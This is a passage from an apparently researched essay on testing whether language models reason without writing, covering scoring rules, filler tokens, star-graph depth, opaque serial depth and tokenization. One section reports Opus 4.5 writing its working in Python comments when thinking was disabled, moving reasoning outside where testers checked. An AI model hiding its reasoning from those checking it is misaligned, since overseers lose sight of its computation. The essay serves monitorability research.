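Greenblatt also warned of the opposite error. Gemini's training probably included few replies that somebody else had started, and the odd format may have lowered its scores. Strict rejection can lower them too. These are some of Greenblatt's results on mathematics, in percent:

| Model | Problems | Plain prompt | With filler | Problem repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
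| Gemini 3 Pro | Generated arithmetic | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Competition mathematics | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generated arithmetic | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Generated arithmetic | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |

Filler tokens helped in every row but the first, where Gemini 3 Pro lost 21 points. Greenblatt doesn't explain the drop, but in the tests on chained facts, some amounts of filler and some numbers of repeats made the Gemini models reason much more often. If Greenblatt scored the arithmetic by the same rule, Gemini 3 Pro may have calculated as well as before but had answers marked wrong because it reasoned. To lose 21 points that way, it would have had to reason in about 40% of its replies. Without the rejection rate, readers can't tell whether the drop came from rejected replies or less accurate arithmetic.

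### Discarding replies and asking again

To avoid penalizing a model for reasoning, a tester can discard those replies instead, but this tends to remove the hard questions. For example, a test might have 50 easy questions, which a model gets right 90% of the time without writing out its reasoning, and 50 hard ones, which it gets right 10% of the time. Its true score is 50%. If the model answers all the easy questions directly but writes out its reasoning on 40 of the hard ones, it scores 46% when those 40 are counted as wrong and 77% (46 out of 60) when they are discarded. Discarding replies probably inflated Claude Opus 4.6's gain from filler in Baherwani and colleagues' tests.

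The tester can also repeat a question until the model answers immediately. Greenblatt did this with Gao's harder question, about Euler and the cube. Gao's market specified a temperature of zero, at which the software always picks the most probable token, and Gemini consistently reasoned before answering at that setting. Greenblatt raised the temperature to 0.3, which adds some randomness, and asked again whenever Gemini reasoned first. All eight answers Greenblatt accepted were right.

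Repeating a question doesn't make it easier, but a tester who gives up on each question after a few attempts will drop the questions on which the model nearly always reasons, and these are likely to be the hard ones.

Asking again can also magnify the effect of a small reporting fault. Suppose a model reasons in 99% of its attempts, and the service fails to report the reasoning in one of every 50 such cases. In 10,000 attempts, the model gives 100 immediate answers and another 198 that only look immediate, so about two-thirds of the answers the tester accepts come from unreported reasoning. If the model reasoned in only 10% of its attempts, the same fault would affect about one accepted answer in 450. The number of attempts behind each accepted answer therefore matters, but Greenblatt doesn't give it for Gemini's eight answers.

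### Working written in a code tool

A model can also move its reasoning somewhere the tester isn't checking. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, found this on FrontierMath, the organisation's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Opus 4.5 did almost as well with thinking disabled as with it on. It was using the Python tool as a notebook, repeatedly writing long comments in its code and having the program print something simple.

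The standard prompt in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* allows the model to "Think out loud and explore the problem", run any Python code, and submit an answer when it is confident. With thinking disabled, Opus 4.5 could still reason in its response and in its code, so the result doesn't show what it can do in its activations alone. Anyone who took "no thinking" to mean no CoT would have concluded, without evidence, that the model solved some extremely hard problems without writing out its reasoning.

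The essay *what is reasoning* reports similar behaviour from older models, which reasoned in a command-line tool when thinking was off. It explains that models learn in training where to put their rough work, so a model that can't use the usual place may use another. A no-CoT test should therefore give the model no tools. If the score barely changes on problems that normally need long working, researchers should read the transcripts before concluding anything about latent reasoning.

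### Problems that should be out of reach

Testers can check all their controls at once by including problems that the model solves easily in writing but shouldn't be able to solve without it. Greenblatt's four-hop questions served as this check for Gemini. Many tasks wouldn't work for this check, because written reasoning makes little difference to how well models do on them. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which analysed over 100 papers and tested 14 models, found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models did almost as well without a chain of thought unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. If a model reasoned in writing despite the controls, its scores on most MMLU questions would hardly change, so the tester wouldn't notice.

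Deep star graphs are much better for this purpose. Fine-tuned Qwen models solve them at a depth of 20 when they write out the path, and GPT-5.4 could presumably do the same. Without solved examples, GPT-5.4 did no better than guessing on its 500 graphs of depth eight. If it had written out the path in one reply in ten, it would have gained about 36 right answers, or nearly four standard deviations. So it almost certainly wasn't using the space before the answer tags, at least in the prompts without examples. It also failed at depth eight with examples, so frequent leaks are unlikely to have produced its headline result of a depth of seven.

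Such checks go out of date as models improve. Gemini 3 Pro could not manage four hops, but Subramani found that GPT-6 Astra can manage four or five. A right answer on four hops could now mean either that the controls failed or that the model is better at latent reasoning.

Testing a range of depths helps to separate the two. A model that reasons internally should do worse as problems get deeper, until it is only guessing. If it writes out its reasoning in 15% of its replies, its skill score will stop falling at about 0.15, however deep the problems become. The test has to include problems deep enough to show whether the score levels off. Astra answered every lookup of up to ten hops correctly, so those results don't show where its accuracy starts to fall and can't serve as a check by themselves.

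### What a tester should publish

Readers need the exact prompt, including the solved examples and any words the tester put at the start of the reply. They also need the reasoning setting, the output limit and a list of any tools. Xu and colleagues print their prompts in full. Greenblatt published the prompts and code for the mathematics tests but shares the competition problems only on request, to keep them out of training data. That is a reasonable compromise, since readers can still run the same procedure on their own problems.

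Beside every score, testers should report the share of replies that contained reasoning, separately for each level of difficulty. They should give the score both with those replies counted as wrong and with them left out. In the example with 100 questions, giving both 46% and 77% would show readers how much the score depends on the treatment of the 40 replies with reasoning. Testers who asked a question again after a reply with reasoning should also state how many attempts each question took and how many questions never got an immediate answer.

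Many services also report how much reasoning took place. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, its interface returns the number of output tokens used for internal reasoning. Subramani's one-line statement that this count was zero for Astra rules out written reasoning of that kind. But the count probably excludes comments in a Python program, so testers should also report the total length of the output, since a three-token reply is too short to contain a page of working anywhere.

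Finally, the report should include a sample of raw replies and the model's scores, with and without written reasoning, on check problems that should be too hard to solve without it. The score with written reasoning is essential because a model that can't solve these problems even in writing would score at chance whether or not the controls had worked.

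## What the measured number counts

Depth is a property of the graph, so a model that solves star graphs of depth eight without writing anything may have taken fewer than eight sequential steps to do it.

### Seven lookups or three rounds

Here is one branch of a star graph with m = 8. The start is S, the goal is H and the correct answer is A:

```
S → A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H
```

A network that traces back one link at a time needs seven lookups. It must find G before F, F before E, and so on down to A.

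Path-merging, the method that Saparov and colleagues found, is faster because each round can double the stretch of path stored with every node. If each node starts with only the node before it, the list for H grows like this:

| Round | Nodes stored with H |
|---|---|
| Before the first | G |
| 1 | G, F |
| 2 | G, F, E, D |
| 3 | G, F, E, D, C, B, A, S |

After three rounds the list contains A, which the network can recognise as the answer because A is next to the start. This method takes more computation in total because the network builds a list for every node on every branch, but it builds these lists in parallel.

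Xu and colleagues write that tracing back from the goal "requires exactly m sequential steps". As a description of tracing link by link, this is off by one, because the answer lies m − 1 links from the goal. As a minimum for the task, it's wrong:

| Depth m | Lookups, one at a time | Rounds of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 3 |
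| 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 257 | 256 | 8 |

The two methods predict different patterns of failure. A network that doubles its reach each round needs three rounds for every depth from six to nine, so its accuracy should change little over that range, apart from any effect of the larger graphs. GPT-5.4's average skill with three examples was 0.63 at depth six, and it failed at depth eight. This drop looks more like tracing link by link, but it could also come from irregular merging, since even Saparov's trained network didn't always make the largest merge available. GPT-5.4's result of seven could therefore mean six lookups in a row, three rounds of merging, or something in between.

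The number of lookups and the number of rounds are both far below the number of layers. The small transformer failed at depth four even with 32 layers, though that depth needs only three lookups or two rounds.

### How many layers a long path needs

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task made up of k hops. In each hop, the model finds the most recent earlier place where the current token appeared and moves to the token that followed it there. They proved that a transformer of reasonable size can do this with about log<sub>2</sub> k layers and can't do it with many fewer, so each extra layer roughly doubles the number of hops the model can make. The transformers they trained on the task had the same threshold.

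They also proved that a transformer can work out which nodes of a graph are connected using a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the greatest distance between connected nodes. This is close to the minimum if a widely used but unproved conjecture about parallel computing is true. The conjecture is that when many machines with little memory each must distinguish one large ring of nodes from two rings of half the size, the number of rounds of communication they need grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

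Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with d layers can decide whether one node leads to another in any graph with up to 2<sup>(d − 20)/2</sup> nodes. That is 64 nodes for 32 layers, 128 for 34 layers and about four million for 64 layers. Their construction lets some attention heads look at later tokens, which standard language models can't do. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, and a model may never learn them, as the experiments on training data showed.

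So a star graph of depth eight, or even 800, doesn't need a deep network, but other planning problems may. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the example of planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. An ordinary computer can solve a standard version efficiently, but under widely believed conjectures no shallow circuit of manageable size can. A model that could look hundreds of steps ahead on star graphs might still have to write out its reasoning on such a problem.

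### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest serial computation its design allows without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret. In an ordinary transformer, people can read every token, so the measure covers a single forward pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine rewriting the network as a circuit of simple operations, each taking one or two numbers. The network's depth is the number of operations on the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They also limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit for any function. They use this measure rather than the simpler count of layers because what counts as a layer is partly convention, and an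 attention layer does more in sequence than a plain multiplication.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth, and we can get such a circuit by splitting the network's big operations into small ones. For example, adding four numbers takes two levels, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log<sub>2</sub> n levels, rounded up.

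The paper's worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which makes two operations in sequence. The second multiplies, adds the four products in two sequential operations, and applies the activation function again, which makes four. The output multiplies and adds, which takes three more. The bound for the whole network is nine.

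The same procedure gives these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 · log<sub>2</sub> T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 · log<sub>2</sub> T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 · log<sub>2</sub> T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 · log<sub>2</sub> T | 11,662 |

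The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research first published a variant called NLS depth in September 2026, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. It allows each operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers and caps the circuit at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its main change is a firmer rule for which steps count as readable. A token counts if the model learned its meaning in pretraining on material that people understand, and if the developer has not added new kinds of output or altered the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. Oddly, reasoning text that turns to gibberish during later training still counts as readable, but the rule lets a developer calculate the depth before training the model.

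For a standard transformer with L layers, a width of d numbers per token and a text of S tokens, they give this approximation:

```
NLS depth ≈ L · (4 · ⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)
```

The brackets mean rounding up. In a network with 60 layers and a width of 4,096 that processes 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations, so the depth is 60 × 82 = 4,920. If a lookup takes one layer, this network can do at most 60 in a row, which helps explain how a model with a depth in the thousands can have a planning horizon of seven.

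Which steps count as readable can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. DiffusionGemma writes by repeatedly revising a whole block of text, and it passes both tokens and vectors of numbers from one revision to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) put its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret what passes between revisions, and at 1.1 times if they can. They favour the lower figure because performance didn't drop when they cut the vectors down to the eight most probable tokens at each position. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as deep, because they judge a model by how its developer built and trained it, not by what researchers later decode.

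### An architectural bound and a measured horizon

Opaque serial depth is a property of the network's design, so a network with random weights has the same calculated bound as the finished model, even though it can't plan at all. A measured horizon depends on what the model has learned and how well the tester elicited it. The bound can rule out an unwritten computation that is too long for the network, while a test can show that the model manages a particular one. A model with a measured horizon of seven may still have room for an eighth step, and one with a bound of 4,920 may leave most of it unused.

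Sheffield and colleagues think it possible that GPT-6 Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models, given Pachocki's statement about its depth. Its time horizon on competition mathematics was nearly nine times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If their guess is right, time horizon doesn't grow in proportion to depth. Extra depth may matter most when it lets a model finish a chain of reasoning that it previously couldn't, but better training could also account for much of the gain.

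Filler tokens change a model's score but barely change its depth. They let the network compute at more positions in parallel, but results still pass only from lower layers to higher ones. By the formula for Gemma 3 27B, lengthening a prompt from 200 to 500 tokens raises the bound by 26, or about 0.2%, and only because attention has to add up contributions from more positions.

Filler raised Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions from 17% to 31%, but the longest possible chain stayed essentially the same. The network may have used the extra positions to try several recalls at once or to keep intermediate results apart. Extra positions could also help it use its layers better. When a graph's links are shuffled, many of the links relevant to a node come later in the prompt, so a standard model can't use them when it processes that node. Tokens placed after the graph can draw on all the links,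 so they could hold the lists for path-merging. Repeating the graph should help for the same reason. Either method might raise a score on star graphs without making the network any deeper.

### Separating recall, breadth and depth

A question about chained facts tests at least two abilities, because the model has to recall each fact and also use it to find the next. Greenblatt's three types of question help to separate them:

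| Type of question | Recall from the weights | Several facts at once | Lookups that depend on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained facts | yes | no | yes |
| Sum of several facts | yes | yes | no |
| Chained facts with tables in the prompt | no | no | yes |

When the problem and tables were repeated, Opus 4.5 answered every three-hop question correctly, so it had enough layers for three dependent lookups. Its low score on ordinary three-hop questions must come mostly from failures to recall the facts.

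The facts in a sum don't depend on one another, unlike those in a two-hop question. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of two-fact sums right but only 60% of two-hop questions. The dependence between hops probably explains part of that gap. The rest may come from the kinds of facts used, since a chain of hops often ends with a little-known prizewinner, while the sums mostly use ages at death and atomic numbers. Sums of many facts test how many independent facts a model can handle at once. Gemini's totals for three or four facts tended to be too low, and Greenblatt suspects that it sometimes skipped one.

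Even the table results don't show how many steps the network takes in sequence. Because everything is in the prompt, the network could connect the first table to the second and the third to the fourth at the same time, and then join the two results. Four hops would take two rounds, and the ten-hop lookups that Astra solved without error would take four. This is much harder when the facts are in the weights, because the network would have to recall the next fact for every possible intermediate answer.

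### When the model is given the plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the need for both planning and recall. They gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named the words to look up, and the model had to add the matching numbers to a running total. When they had to answer without writing out their work, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reach 80% accuracy with two words in a turn. When they could write it out, DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, handled about 200 words in a turn, and GPT-5 handled over 1,000.

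Sinha and colleagues cite the failure at two words as evidence that transformers need written reasoning for sequential tasks, but this task is hardly sequential. The two lookups don't depend on each other, and the order of addition doesn't matter, so a shortage of layers is an unlikely cause. The strict threshold may partly explain the failure, since a model that is right 79% of the time counts as failing. Each step in the task also combines finding a number, reading the total and adding. Models did much better on these operations separately, so a step isn't equivalent to one hop.

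With one word per turn, Qwen3-32B's accuracy stayed above 50% for several turns but fell below that within 15 turns. These turns don't count as unwritten steps, because the model wrote down the new total each time.

A formula from the same paper helps to interpret any horizon that testers measure in steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and one error ruins the answer, the number of steps at which overall success falls to s is:

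```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

If every hop had the same chance of success, Gemini's 60% on two-hop questions would mean about 77.5% per hop and a horizon of 2.7 hops at 50% success. Raising the per-hop rate to 90% would extend the horizon to 6.6 hops. A model's horizon could more than double because it recalls facts more reliably, with no change in its depth. Assuming a constant rate is crude, however. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell over successive turns, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and hops inside a network may also differ in reliability.

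### Answers of several tokens

A no-CoT test removes the text before the answer, but the answer itself may take several forward passes. The number of passes depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reports that Llama 3 writes a three-digit number such as 578 as one token, while Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 write it as three. A Qwen model can therefore work out the 7 after it has written the 5, but a Llama model has to work out all three digits in one pass.

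Baeumel and colleagues tested whether this matters by training four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers. They varied separately how the numbers in the question and the number in the answer were split, and they reversed the digits so that each could be worked out from the ones before. These are the average scores of the five best versions of each model:

| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Correct (%) |
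|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100 |
| Single digits | One token | 98.9 |
| One token | Single digits | 98.6 |
| One token | One token | 85.3 |

The two mixed designs are nearly tied, so these scores alone don't show that the answer's format determines the result. The training runs are better evidence, since models that wrote single digits learned with similar ease however the question was split. Just before the answer began, the researchers could read all three digits from the final layer of models that answered in one token, but only the first digit from models that wrote single digits. Accuracy on the other two stayed near chance. The simplest explanation is that the network hadn't computed those digits yet, though they may have been present in a form that the method can't detect.

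When the digits are written in their usual order, the first digit can depend on a carry from the later ones. With this order, the networks represented some of the later digits early, but incompletely. The extra passes therefore help less when the start of an answer depends on the rest.

This affects some of the arithmetic results. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models use single-digit tokens and that GPT-style tokenizers group up to three digits, so the same answer takes seven or eight passes in one model and three in another. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on such products, probably using several passes per answer. Baeumel and colleagues found that 83 of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning compared models with different number formats without saying so.

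Node labels raise a similar problem. A star graph with 51 nodes needs at least 41 labels of two or more digits. GPT-4o can read each of these as a single token, but Qwen models split them into separate digits. If the start leads to nodes 31 and 37, a Qwen model can write the 3 before it has chosen between them, then choose the next digit in a second pass. That pass gives the network another attempt with some branches already ruled out, although the path is no shorter. Xu and colleagues' small transformer avoids this problem because it has one token for each node.

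For graphs, testers can use labels that are single tokens in every model they compare. Short common words often work, and Sinha and colleagues chose such words partly for this reason. If answers must be longer, testers can check that the possible answers all begin with different tokens and score only the first token. For arithmetic, they can report the number of tokens in each answer and compare models that split numbers into tokens the same way, as Baeumel and colleagues recommend. Changing how numbers are written is a less reliable control. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some models did as well or better with one of the alternative formats, while Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did badly with all of them. A change in score may therefore reflect an unfamiliar format instead of the number of passes.
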